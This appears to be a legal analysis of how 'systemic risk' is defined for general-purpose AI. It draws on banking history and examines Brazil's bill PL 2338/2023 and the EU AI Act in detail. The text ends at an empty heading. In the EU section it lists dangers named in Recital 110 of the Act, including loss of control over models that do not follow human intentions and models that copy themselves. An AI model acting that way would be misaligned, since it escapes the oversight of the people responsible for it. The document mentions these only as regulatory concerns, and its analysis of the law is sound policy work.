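# How AI laws define systemic risk from general-purpose generative models

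## Where the term "systemic risk" comes from

Some AI laws place fairly light duties on most makers of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and require a smaller group to also find and reduce serious dangers in what they build. Under the EU AI Act, for example, every provider of a general-purpose model has transparency and copyright duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that only providers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out substantial risk management.

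The definition of systemic risk therefore determines which models carry the extra duties, and on what ground. In Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, the ground is a significant impact on fundamental rights, while in the EU Act it is the capabilities of the most advanced models, together with effects on the Union market. The term "systemic risk" comes from banking, where it referred to the danger that trouble at one bank would cause the others to fail.

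### A bank run that spreads

A bank lends or invests most of its deposits. It often keeps less than five percent of them in cash, according to *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008). If enough depositors want their money on the same day, the bank cannot pay them, even if its loans are sound and would eventually have covered every deposit. It sells what it can at whatever price it can get, then defaults.

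One bank's failure can spread if other banks have lent to it or hold deposits there. Suppose Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, and the loss exceeds B's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. B then defaults on its debt to Bank C, and C defaults too if its capital is too small to absorb the loss. Kaufman and Scott (2003) trace this sequence in *What Is Systemic Risk* and define systemic risk as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than only in individual parts. They add that the risk is visible when most or all of the parts move together, so that bank failures cluster.

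The image of a chain goes back at least to Kaufman (1996), whose *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* defined systemic risk as the probability that some event will set off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". Hacker and colleagues credit this wording to Schwarcz, who quoted it in 2008. Schwarcz compared it with two other definitions then in use and found that they differed on what the trigger was and what counted as the result. They shared only the idea that a trigger leads to a chain of bad economic consequences. His own working definition adds that the chain of failures or losses ends up making capital more expensive or harder to get for everyone else.

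Banks can also fail together without a chain reaction. Kaufman and Scott found three separate meanings of "systemic risk". The first is a big shock to the economy that can hit nearly every bank at once, without spreading from one bank to another. The second is a chain reaction, in which only the first bank need be exposed to the original trouble, which then spreads through the debts between banks. The third is a common shock, in which depositors see one bank fail, look for others that resemble it, and withdraw their money before they have finished checking.

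The American bank failures of March 2023 look most like a common shock. Kelly and Rose (2025) describe the sequence in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*. On March 8, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Within the same half hour, Silvergate, a smaller bank that served the crypto industry, announced that it was closing. The next day, Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked for $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for more than $100 billion the following day. Regulators closed it on March 10, the same day that Signature Bank in New York lost 20 percent of its deposits and First Republic in San Francisco lost 14 percent. Regulators seized Signature two days later and First Republic on May 1. Kelly and Rose argue that depositors had reason to flee these banks in particular.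 The worst-hit banks had built their business around venture capital and crypto firms, and the news cast doubt on that whole line of business.

*Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, explains the "systemic risk exception" in US banking law. The federal deposit insurer must normally wind up a failed bank in the cheapest way. It may depart from that rule if the Treasury Secretary finds that following it would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that other action would avoid or reduce the harm. The Secretary made that finding for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature on March 12, 2023, and the insurer then protected every deposit, including those above the usual limit of $250,000. The test concerns harm to the wider economy or financial system, regardless of how much the bank's own customers stand to lose.

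True chain reactions of bank failures seem to be rarer than the image of falling dominoes suggests. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. Kaufman and Scott report a congressional staff study of what would have happened without government protection. It found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none if they had lost ten cents. The role of contagion in the Great Depression is more contested. About 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Schwarcz cites one estimate that attributes a third to a half of bank failures in the period to contagion and illiquidity, and another study that attributes most of them to the banks' own weaknesses.

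The EU wrote systemic risk into its financial law after the 2008 crisis. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c), as amended in 2019, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy of the Union, or of even one member state, and for the functioning of the internal market. It adds that any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. A recital in the original 2010 text gives three main criteria for judging that importance: size, substitutability (whether others could do the same job if this one failed) and interconnectedness. The criteria do not include how sophisticated a firm is, so the EU AI Act departs from the financial tradition by focusing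 on the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake, because research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on how the parts of the system interact.

Still, the concept lawmakers adopted was unsettled, and Hacker and colleagues are too generous in calling it "well defined in finance". Kaufman and Scott call its precise meaning ambiguous, and in 1995 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thought the definition still somewhat unsettled. *Notes from the Vault*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, rates Kaufman and Scott's definition as probably the best to date but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For instance, it is hard to tell precisely whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock during the 2007–2008 crisis carried a risk of breakdown for the financial system.

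Schwarcz wanted to keep the term narrow. He distinguished it from *systematic* risk, the ordinary market swings that affect nearly all investors and can't be avoided by diversifying. He also warned against using "systemic" after the event as a political label for any large failure. He argued for regulation because a firm that takes a risk keeps the profit while the whole market shares the danger, so no firm has enough reason to hold back on its own. This argument applies fairly easily to AI, since a company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses will not bear most of the harm if the model goes wrong.

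### Models, systems and general purpose

In banking, "the system" means all the banks and markets together, whereas AI laws use "system" for a single working product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent line between a system and a model. It proposes one for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement in which a computer combines those numbers). A system is the model plus the other components people need in order to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, the service that ran on it in early 2023, was a system.

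The distinction between a model and the service built on it affects who has to fix a problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may still have been inside the model, where a remedy aimed at the service would not remove it. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because the components they had added led the model to produce the material.

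Brazil's bill regulates general-purpose AI systems, while the EU's systemic-risk rules regulate general-purpose AI models. A fault in one model can reach every product that companies build on it. This spread, called propagation, is the closest parallel in AI to the debts that link banks.

A model is general-purpose when it can perform many distinct tasks competently and companies can build it into many products. The idea is recent. Sun and colleagues find that definitions from 2016 to 2020 treated a model as a statistical tool for a specific task. The term "foundation model", for a model trained on massive amounts of data that can be adapted to a wide variety of tasks, dates from 2021. The first draft of the EU AI Act did not cover general-purpose models, according to an introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Legislators added them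 as generative AI spread.

It remains unclear whether a model that is broad within only one field counts as general-purpose under the EU Act. The Act requires "significant generality" but barely explains the term, so lawyers could argue either way about a model with many uses in biology and none outside it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the Act ambiguous on biological models, but argues that ESM3, which works with proteins, meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk.

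Generative AI produces or substantially alters text, images, audio, video or code. A model that can only draw human faces is generative but not general-purpose. The large language models behind chatbots are both, and most of the debate about systemic risk concerns models like them.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act also defines "risk", as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. The simplest method is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million people then counts as the same risk as the certainty of harming a thousand, since the expected number of victims is a thousand in both cases. But a million injuries at once could overwhelm hospitals and courts that would cope with a thousand. Multiplying doesn't account for this difference unless the estimate of severity already includes the extra damage caused by harms happening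 together.

### Fundamental rights

The financial definitions measure harm by its effect on the economy. AI laws also protect fundamental rights, the rights that a constitution or charter guarantees. These rights come mainly from the Constitution of 1988 in Brazil and the Charter of Fundamental Rights in the EU. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act refers to rights "enshrined in the Charter" (consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

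Individual rights, such as privacy, free expression and equality, protect a person from interference or unequal treatment. A person whose rights are violated can often point to the act that caused it, such as a leaked medical file or a loan refused because of race. Social rights entitle people to things that institutions usually have to provide, such as health care, education and decent work. Brazil's Constitution lists social rights in a separate article, which also includes food, housing and social security. The EU Charter also covers health care, education and work, but some of its social provisions are "principles", which courts can use only to interpret or review the laws that implement them.

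AI can damage a social right without obviously wronging anyone in particular. Suppose that most schools in a country adopt tutoring products built on the same model, and the model explains fractions badly. Pupils across the country would learn less mathematics, but no single pupil could easily show what they lost or identify the lesson in which they lost it. The problem may therefore go undetected under a law that relies on individual complaints.

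### Four dimensions of a systemic harm

Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and complexity science, which studies how interacting parts produce results that nobody could predict from the parts alone. They drew four dimensions of systemic risk from these definitions.

- **Scale.** The harm reaches a large portion of an entire system.
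- **Collective harm.** The damage can exceed the sum of what individuals lose, as when a social institution stops doing its job. In a banking crisis, a company that never had an account at the failed bank may still find that nobody will lend to it.
- **Irreversibility.** The harm may last for a long time or for good.
- **Complexity.** Connections between the parts pass a failure along, and the outcome is at least partly unpredictable.

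Scale and complexity come almost directly from finance. Irreversibility fits banking less well, because Kaufman and Scott expected some withdrawals in a panic to reverse once depositors had distinguished sound banks from unsound ones. Irreversibility matters more for harms such as climate damage or the lasting exclusion of a group from public life.

The four dimensions are qualitative criteria. Hacker and colleagues do not specify how many people a harm must reach or how to weigh the dimensions against one another. They also hedge two of the dimensions, writing that systemic harm "at times" exceeds the sum of individual harms and is "potentially" irreversible. A risk could presumably count as systemic without scoring high on all four, which leaves regulators a lot of discretion.

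The dimensions separate a systemic harm from a serious individual one. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to the murder of children. That was a grave wrong to him, but they would not call it systemic if such cases remain rare.

A systemic harm is hard to distinguish from a large number of separate harms, because the totals can be identical. Suppose a hundred employers use AI to screen the same hundred qualified applicants, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects ten, for a total of a thousand wrongful rejections. If the tools are unrelated and their errors fall evenly, each applicant is rejected by ten employers and can still be hired by the other ninety. If all the tools run on one model with one fault, all hundred employers reject the same ten people. The total is the same, but those ten people cannot get a job in that market, even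 by applying elsewhere, which is the usual answer to an unfair employer.

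## Brazil's bill: risk defined by its impact on fundamental rights

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would focus on the damage to those ten applicants' rights to work and to equal treatment. It defines systemic risk by that kind of damage and does not consider how a fault spreads. The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025.

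### From a principle to a definition

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill on May 3, 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English version of his text, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*. The bill mentioned systemic risks only in a list of principles, where Art. 3, XI called for their "prevention, precaution and mitigation", whether they came from intended uses of AI, unintended uses or unforeseen effects. Art. 4 defined eight terms, but not systemic risk. The bill also had little on general-purpose systems. Providers had to classify the risk level of every AI system in a preliminary assessment before release, and providers of general-purpose systems had to include the intended purposes in that assessment. A principle can help a judge interpret other rules, but the bill did not make systemic risk a ground for any specific duty on companies.

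In May 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, proposed rules for general-purpose systems. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and proposes the bill's wording. On November 28, 2024, he put forward a new text of the whole bill, with a definition of systemic risk, in *Complementação de Voto*, a supplement to his report for the Senate's temporary committee on AI. He described systemic risk as a "filter" for specific, additional duties on general-purpose AI.

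By then, Art. 3, XI no longer included the word "systemic" and covered the prevention of all kinds of risks and harms. The term had gone from being part of a principle for all AI to being a condition that determines which developers of one kind of AI have extra duties. A study of the bill by the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, FIEMG (2025), still lists compensation for harm from systemic risks among the bill's principles.

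Gomes kept the definition word for word in a second *Complementação de Voto*, dated December 3. The committee approved his text on December 5, and the full Senate did so on December 10. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's progress, lists one change of wording in the plenary, to Art. 44, which covers a public database of high-risk AI. That change left the rules for general-purpose AI, in Arts. 29 to 33, unchanged.

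### The wording

Art. 4, XXX defines systemic risk as "potential adverse negative effects arising from a general-purpose and generative AI system", with "significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights".

Because the effects need only be "potential", a regulator can act before anyone has been harmed. But the definition in Art. 4, XXX sets no minimum likelihood, so read literally, it would cover a grave outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance. By contrast, Arts. 14 and 15 make both the probability and the severity of harm relevant for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Art. 29 limits the definition's reach in practice, since a developer has to consider only the uses it can reasonably expect.

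"Adverse negative effects" is redundant, because an adverse effect is already negative. Courts tend to presume that every word in a statute adds meaning, and it is hard to say what "negative" adds here. A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't address misuse, whereas the 2023 principle expressly covered both intentional and unintentional uses. A fraudster who clones a voice intends the result, and a developer could argue that the harm arises from the fraudster rather than from the system. That argument would probably fail, since "arising from" is broad, but the 2023 wording would have ruled it out.

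It is also unclear whether a system has to be both general-purpose and generative. The grammar suggests that it does, because the definition refers to a single system and joins the two descriptions with "and". Art. 31 applies only to developers of generative AI, so the drafters had a way to refer to generative systems when they meant only those. The bill's history suggests that a system does not have to be both. Gomes explains that he accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira to bring generative systems into Art. 30, whose duties had been for general-purpose systems. If a system now had to be both, an amendment meant to widen the rule would have narrowed it.

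Large language models are both general-purpose and generative, so it hardly matters for them whether the bill's definition of systemic risk requires both. It could matter for a tool that only clones voices, which is generative but not general-purpose. If the definition requires both, the tool could not pose a systemic risk under the bill, however much fraud people committed with it.

The definition depends mostly on the phrase "significant impact", which the bill does not define. It could cover a small loss of privacy for fifty million people or the wrongful imprisonment of one person. The phrase is also ambiguous, in the Portuguese as in the English, because it can describe either the effects or the system. If it describes the system, a chatbot that already plays a large part in schools and hospitals would pose a systemic risk if it had any potential adverse effect. The more natural reading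 is that the effects have to be significant. Art. 46 lists subjects on which the ANPD may issue binding rules with other regulators, and this threshold is not among them, though the ANPD could perhaps rely on its broader power to issue general rules on AI.

"Social" fundamental rights could mean either the social rights in Art. 6 of the Constitution or rights that belong to society as a whole. The first reading fits the rest of the bill better. Art. 2, VI gives the value of human work as the leading example of social rights, and Art. 3, XIV lists individual, social, collective and economic rights separately. If "social" meant "belonging to society as a whole", the bill would not need to list collective rights as well.

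On this reading, the tutoring products that explain fractions badly could pose a systemic risk, because education is a social right. Art. 11 would also help, since it lets people defend their rights in court collectively as well as individually. But this reading leaves collective rights, such as the right to a healthy environment, out of Art. 4, XXX. Read literally, the definition could even require harm to both individual and social rights, though it is hard to see why a mass violation of privacy should not count just because it did not also harm a social right such as education or health.

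### What the definition leaves out

The definition does not depend on a system's capabilities, training compute or number of users, and it does not mention propagation or market effects. Unlike the EU AI Act, Brazil's bill would treat an old, modest model and a new, powerful one alike if they posed the same danger to rights.

Some of the missing ideas appear elsewhere in the bill. Art. 4, III describes a general-purpose system as one that is built on a model trained on large-scale data, can do many different tasks and can become part of other systems. These features define the whole class and do not distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Art. 32 deals with developers who supply their systems to other businesses, which is how faults propagate. Art. 67 lists the number of users affected among the factors that regulators must weigh when they set different rules for small companies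 and start-ups.

Reach used to have a larger role in the bill. The 2023 version let the authority add new high-risk uses where AI operated on a large scale, "taking into account the number of people affected" along with geographical extent, duration and frequency. In November 2024 Gomes accepted a request from Senator Izalci Lucas to remove the large-scale criterion, in the same revision that added the definition of systemic risk. His reason was that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. This seems to confuse the scale of the training data with the scale of use, since the 2023 wording, at least, referred to the number of people affected. Senator Mara Gabrilli had proposed keeping the criterion but tying it to a risk of harm, which would have addressed most of his concern.

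A definition without numbers will not go out of date when developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, and it can cover a modest model that does serious damage in, say, public health care. But developers and regulators cannot tell from any measurement whether a system qualifies.

### The duties in Arts. 29 to 33

Art. 12 now makes the preliminary assessment optional for most AI, though carrying one out counts as good practice that can reduce a later penalty. Art. 29 keeps it compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative systems. Before release, they must document how they built the system and assess its expected levels of risk, "including potential systemic risk".

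If the assessment finds systemic risk, Art. 30 adds seven requirements, which the developer has to meet before offering the system commercially:

1. Describe the general-purpose AI model.
2. Document the tests and analyses done to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, where appropriate and technically feasible.
3. Document the risks that remain after development and that the developer cannot mitigate.
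4. Use only datasets that comply with the law, including data protection law, and govern them properly.
5. Publish a summary of the training data.
6. Design the system to use less energy and fewer resources and to produce less waste.
7. Write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for the developers, distributors and companies that will use the system.

These requirements apply whether the developer supplies the system on its own, inside another product, as an online service or under a free and open-source license. Art. 1 exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real conditions, so a company could keep a powerful system for its own research without having to meet the requirements.

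Five of the seven requirements oblige the developer to write something down or publish it. The requirement on lawful data largely restates existing duties, and Art. 62 requires any developer that uses copyrighted material to publish a summary of it. Art. 30 sets no maximum level of risk, so it does not stop a developer from releasing a system after testing reveals a serious danger that the developer documents but cannot remove. To stop the release, a regulator would have to rely on other provisions, such as the general duty in Art. 17 to keep AI systems safe and respect the rights of the people they affect.

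The duty to reduce risk is clearer in Art. 31, which covers every developer of a generative system, with or without systemic risk. Before commercial release, the developer must identify, analyze and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, free expression and access to information. Regulators can demand evidence of these measures in a formal proceeding. So even a small company with a narrow image generator has to mitigate risks to fundamental rights, and a finding of systemic risk would mainly add documentation, data and energy duties. The definition of systemic risk therefore matters less than its place in the bill suggests. It is also odd that the word "mitigation" appears in the lighter of the bill's two tiers.

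Art. 32 applies when a developer offers its system for other companies to use in building their own services, for instance through an API, which lets one program use another. The developer has to cooperate with those companies for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect the rights set out in the law. In December 2024, Gomes added the words "to the extent of their participation", which a model developer could cite if a customer's own changes had caused the harm.

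Developers may draw up codes of good practice to show that they comply with Art. 30, and under Art. 33 the ANPD approves these codes for general-purpose systems. Under Art. 40, regulators must consider voluntary membership in a code when setting a penalty. Art. 33 also requires the ANPD to decide, with other regulators, when to simplify or waive the duties in this part of the bill, based on the risk and the state of the technology. The article gives the ANPD no power to add duties, so if the seven requirements prove too weak, stricter ones would probably have to come through another provision or through Congress.

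### Developers judge their own systems

Art. 30 applies only to systems with systemic risk, and the developer assesses whether its system has that risk, so a company makes the first decision about its own obligations. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect. It could call the impact insignificant because each error is minor, or significant because the errors affect the health care of millions. The wording supports either answer, but the developer faces seven more requirements only if it calls the impact significant.

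There is a fair case for letting the developer assess its system first, since it knows the most about the system before release. Under Art. 12, the regulator (ANPD) can correct that assessment by reclassifying the system after hearing the company, and can order a full study of the system's effects on rights.

These checks have become weaker since 2023. The original bill required providers to keep a record of the assessment when they concluded that a system was not high-risk, and it made a "fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful" assessment subject to penalties. Neither provision appears in Art. 12, although a false assessment would presumably still breach Art. 29. The November 2024 text let both the ANPD and industry regulators demand an assessment, while the December text gives that power only to industry regulators. A general-purpose system belongs to no single industry, so the ANPD would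 probably have to rely on Art. 47, which gives it full powers over economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

The bill could easily have required every developer to send its assessment to the ANPD, even when the assessment found no systemic risk. The people with the most reason to check a negative finding would then at least know it existed.

### A reference to the wrong section

Art. 29 requires the developer's assessment to consider reasonably expected uses and the criteria "under Section I of this Chapter – High Risk". But Art. 29 is in Chapter IV, on governance. Section I of that chapter, called "General Provisions", has a single article and no criteria. The high-risk rules are in Section III of Chapter III.

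The label makes the intention fairly clear. The sentence also contains "respectively", which would make sense if an earlier draft had cited Art. 14 for the list of uses and Art. 15 for the criteria. A court would probably follow the label and treat the number as a mistake. The error appears in the committee's text of December 3, 2024. Senate staff attached a revised text on December 19, after the vote, and such revisions can correct cross-references.

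The definition in Art. 4, XXX is vague and relies on its reference to Art. 15 for most of the detail. Art. 15 lists eleven criteria that a developer can assess, including whether harm is reversible, whether the system affects vulnerable groups, how far its risks extend, how likely they are, and whether the system endangers free expression or the democratic process. One criterion uses the word "systemic" to describe a high potential for harm, such as damage to cybersecurity or violence against vulnerable groups.

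Even with the reference corrected, the criteria are hard to apply to general-purpose systems. They help a regulator decide whether a particular use of AI is high-risk, such as sorting emergency calls or selecting students, but a general-purpose system has thousands of uses. The bill does not explain how to judge a whole system from its risky uses. For example, if employers can be expected to screen applicants with a system, it is unclear whether that makes the system high-risk, systemically risky or both.

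### Sanctions

Under Art. 50, the authority may warn or fine a company that breaks the rules, publicize the violation, bar the company for up to five years from the bill's program for supervised testing, or prohibit the use of particular databases. It can also suspend the development, supply or operation of the system, in whole or in part, temporarily or permanently.

The clause on fines gives two figures, R$50 million per violation and 2 percent of the company's or group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, before taxes, but its wording leaves the upper limit unclear. The two figures are equal for a group with Brazilian revenue of R$2.5 billion. For a group with R$10 billion, 2 percent would be R$200 million, and the company would argue that R$50 million is the ceiling. Revenue outside Brazil does not count, so suspension would probably be the more serious threat to a large foreign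 developer.

Regulators must consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith, the degree of harm and any steps the company took to reduce risk. They can act before a case ends if they have reason to fear harm that would be hard or impossible to repair. These measures do not replace compensation. Under Art. 37, a judge must shift the burden of proof to the company when the way an AI system works would make it too hard for a victim to prove a claim.

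### Objections and proposals

Industry resisted the bill in the Senate. Shortly before the committee's vote, the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira proposed limiting the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems. Under their amendments, the maker of a chatbot might have had none of these duties until somebody used it for a purpose on the high-risk list.

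Gomes rejected the amendments, saying the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk. That answers the complaint only for Art. 30. The compulsory assessment in Art. 29, the mitigation duty in Art. 31 and the duty to cooperate in Art. 32 apply without a finding of systemic risk, so the senators' complaint about how widely the rules apply was partly justified.

Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to delete Art. 31 and to remove serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity and free expression from the incidents that companies have to report. He argued that such terms invite ambiguity and excessive interpretation. Gomes replied that information integrity is a settled concept at the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20. International use shows that governments accept the concept, but developers still wouldn't know how much misinformation makes an incident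 serious. On the day of the committee's vote, Gomes did accept Rogério's amendment on online content. It leaves to separate legislation any rules on the circulation of content that may affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it.

Civil society groups were more satisfied. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* compared the November and December versions and concluded that the bill still protected fundamental rights. The organization also welcomed the committee's unanimous vote. More than 35,000 people had registered their support on Congress's website. This suggests that a rights-based approach has its own political base in Brazil, though it doesn't show that the definition of systemic risk is workable. Gomes presented the November text as a departure from Europe's "precautionary" approach, with less regulation in advance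 and more after the fact.

In the Chamber, professor André Filipe Batista proposed adding three terms to Art. 4 of the bill (*Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, slides, July 2025). An adverse effect would be an unwanted, unintentional or unexpected consequence of an AI system that can harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people use the system as directed. An adverse event would be a failure or unexpected behavior that reveals a risk or produces an adverse effect, even if no harm follows immediately. A limitation or contraindication of use would be a situation in which people should not use the system because of its risks or technical limits.

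The vocabulary resembles that of a medicine leaflet, and he also proposed a similar document for users of AI systems, a short text in plain language listing a system's purpose, when to avoid it and its known adverse effects. He also wanted developers and companies that deploy high-risk AI to keep monitoring adverse effects after release, which he expected to catch problems before they ended in court. He argued that if the law did not set requirements, each regulator could set different ones and the market would stall. He wanted the burden to vary with the risk and the size of the company.

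The term "adverse event" seems the most useful of these. Art. 42 requires companies to report serious incidents, whereas Batista's term would also cover near misses, which could reveal a fault in a shared model before it hurts many people. His definition of an adverse effect is less helpful for interpreting Art. 4, XXX. It clarifies "effects" but not "significant", the word that determines which systems qualify, and it extends beyond fundamental rights by including "legitimate interests".

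Gomes had given the main argument against such detail in November 2024, when he rejected an unrelated amendment on AI in the public sector. He wrote that very prescriptive provisions conflicted with the choice to base the law on principles, which was meant to keep the law from becoming obsolete. (He accepted part of that amendment five days later.) The argument is reasonable for technical standards, which change quickly, but weaker for a term that triggers legal duties, because a company needs to know whether those duties apply before it can follow any principle.

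### Where the bill stands

Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on June 9, 2026, that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote on the bill until the two houses could agree. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Paraíba, was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta has a practical reason to seek agreement first, because Art. 65 of the Constitution sends a bill back to the first house if the second amends it.

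Much of the argument since then has been about other parts of the bill. Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reports that Congress's advisory council on communication debated on August 3 whether AI companies should pay journalists and others for their material. Later that month, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur. The bill therefore appears to remain before the Chamber in December 2026, with the Senate's definition of systemic risk in place but still open to amendment.

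## The EU AI Act: risk tied to the most advanced models

Unlike Brazil's bill, which ignores a system's capabilities, the EU AI Act bases its definition of systemic risk on them. However much harm a danger could do, it counts as systemic only if it is tied specifically to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

### The definition in its parts

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* determines which models count as models with systemic risk, while Article 3(65) defines the risk itself. The definition has four parts:

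1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, the common market of the EU's member states.
3. That impact comes either from the reach of the models or from harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
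4. The risk can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build products on it and on to their customers.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The standard is therefore relative to other models. It doesn't require any particular skill, such as writing malicious software, or any impact. The article also doesn't specify how many models count as "most advanced" or at what date to make the comparison.

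Reach is an odd reason to call a model a risk, because a model with hundreds of millions of users has a large impact on the market even if it works perfectly. The word "risk" presumably adds the requirement that there be some chance of harm.

Of the interests that can suffer negative effects, "society as a whole" is the vaguest. A judgment on the Digital Services Act, an EU law regulating online platforms, may help clarify it. According to the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, the court held that systemic risks are those that could affect a significant part of the Union's population, rejecting Amazon's argument that they had to originate in systems. On that test, the ten job applicants whom every employer's tool rejects would be too few to count as society, though they could still rely on the reference to fundamental rights.

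The condition about the value chain excludes little. A model is general-purpose partly because companies can build it into many products, so nearly any fault in the model can spread through them. Deliberate misuse fits the condition less well. If a terrorist gets advice on a toxin directly from a chatbot, the harm does not pass through a series of businesses. A regulator would have to argue that the ability to give such advice spreads, because every product that runs on the model has that ability too.

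### The examples in Recital 110

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles but not to override them. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of research on large-scale harms, quotes the opening examples: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

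Negotiators had a full draft of the recital by December 6, 2023, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The draft went on to list dangers that international work on AI had already identified:

- misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions
- lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
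- help with hacking, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

Of the risks listed, only the chain reaction closely resembles systemic risk in banking. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the reference to weapons suggests legislators were thinking beyond models that work with human language. The draft also included the spread of "otherwise harmful content", which could have covered almost anything offensive, but the final recital omits that phrase.

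Some of these dangers, such as models copying themselves, hardly arise with weak models, but others, such as discrimination, also arise with much older software. The recital therefore leaves unclear whether a familiar harm can be "specific" to the most advanced models.

### How the wording arose in 2023

Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces the rules to a gap in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission concentrated on companies that built AI systems for high-risk uses and asked the suppliers of trained models only to cooperate with them. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on December 6, 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. That position extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but a provider could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

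The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with a text that required the makers of all foundation models to identify and reduce the dangers they could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights or to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This duty was closer in substance to Brazil's later bill than to the final EU Act because it did not depend on how advanced a model was.

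The category of systemic risk came from an attempt to merge the two positions. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated November 28. That version already required the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. It measured harm by the effect on "products, capital and services" and on society, including risks to national security, public policy and public health, but did not mention fundamental rights.

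The November note also said that one reason to single out the most capable models was that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when a company develops and releases them. At this stage, however, a model could also qualify through its reach alone. The draft presumed that a model had enough reach once 10,000 registered business users in the Union had access to it.

Eight days later, the December compromise added fundamental rights, safety, public security and the value chain to the definition, and dropped reach as a separate route to classification. It required both a significant market impact through reach and negative effects on one of the protected interests. Negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8. The final law replaced the compromise's "and" with "or", so either is enough.

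Recital 111 of the EU AI Act still reflects the abandoned option of classifying models by their reach. It says a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The European Commission describes the rules as covering the "most advanced or most impactful" models. Both descriptions are broader than Article 3(65), under which reach matters only for a risk that is already specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 also states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", a premise that critics dispute.

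### Three readings of "specific"

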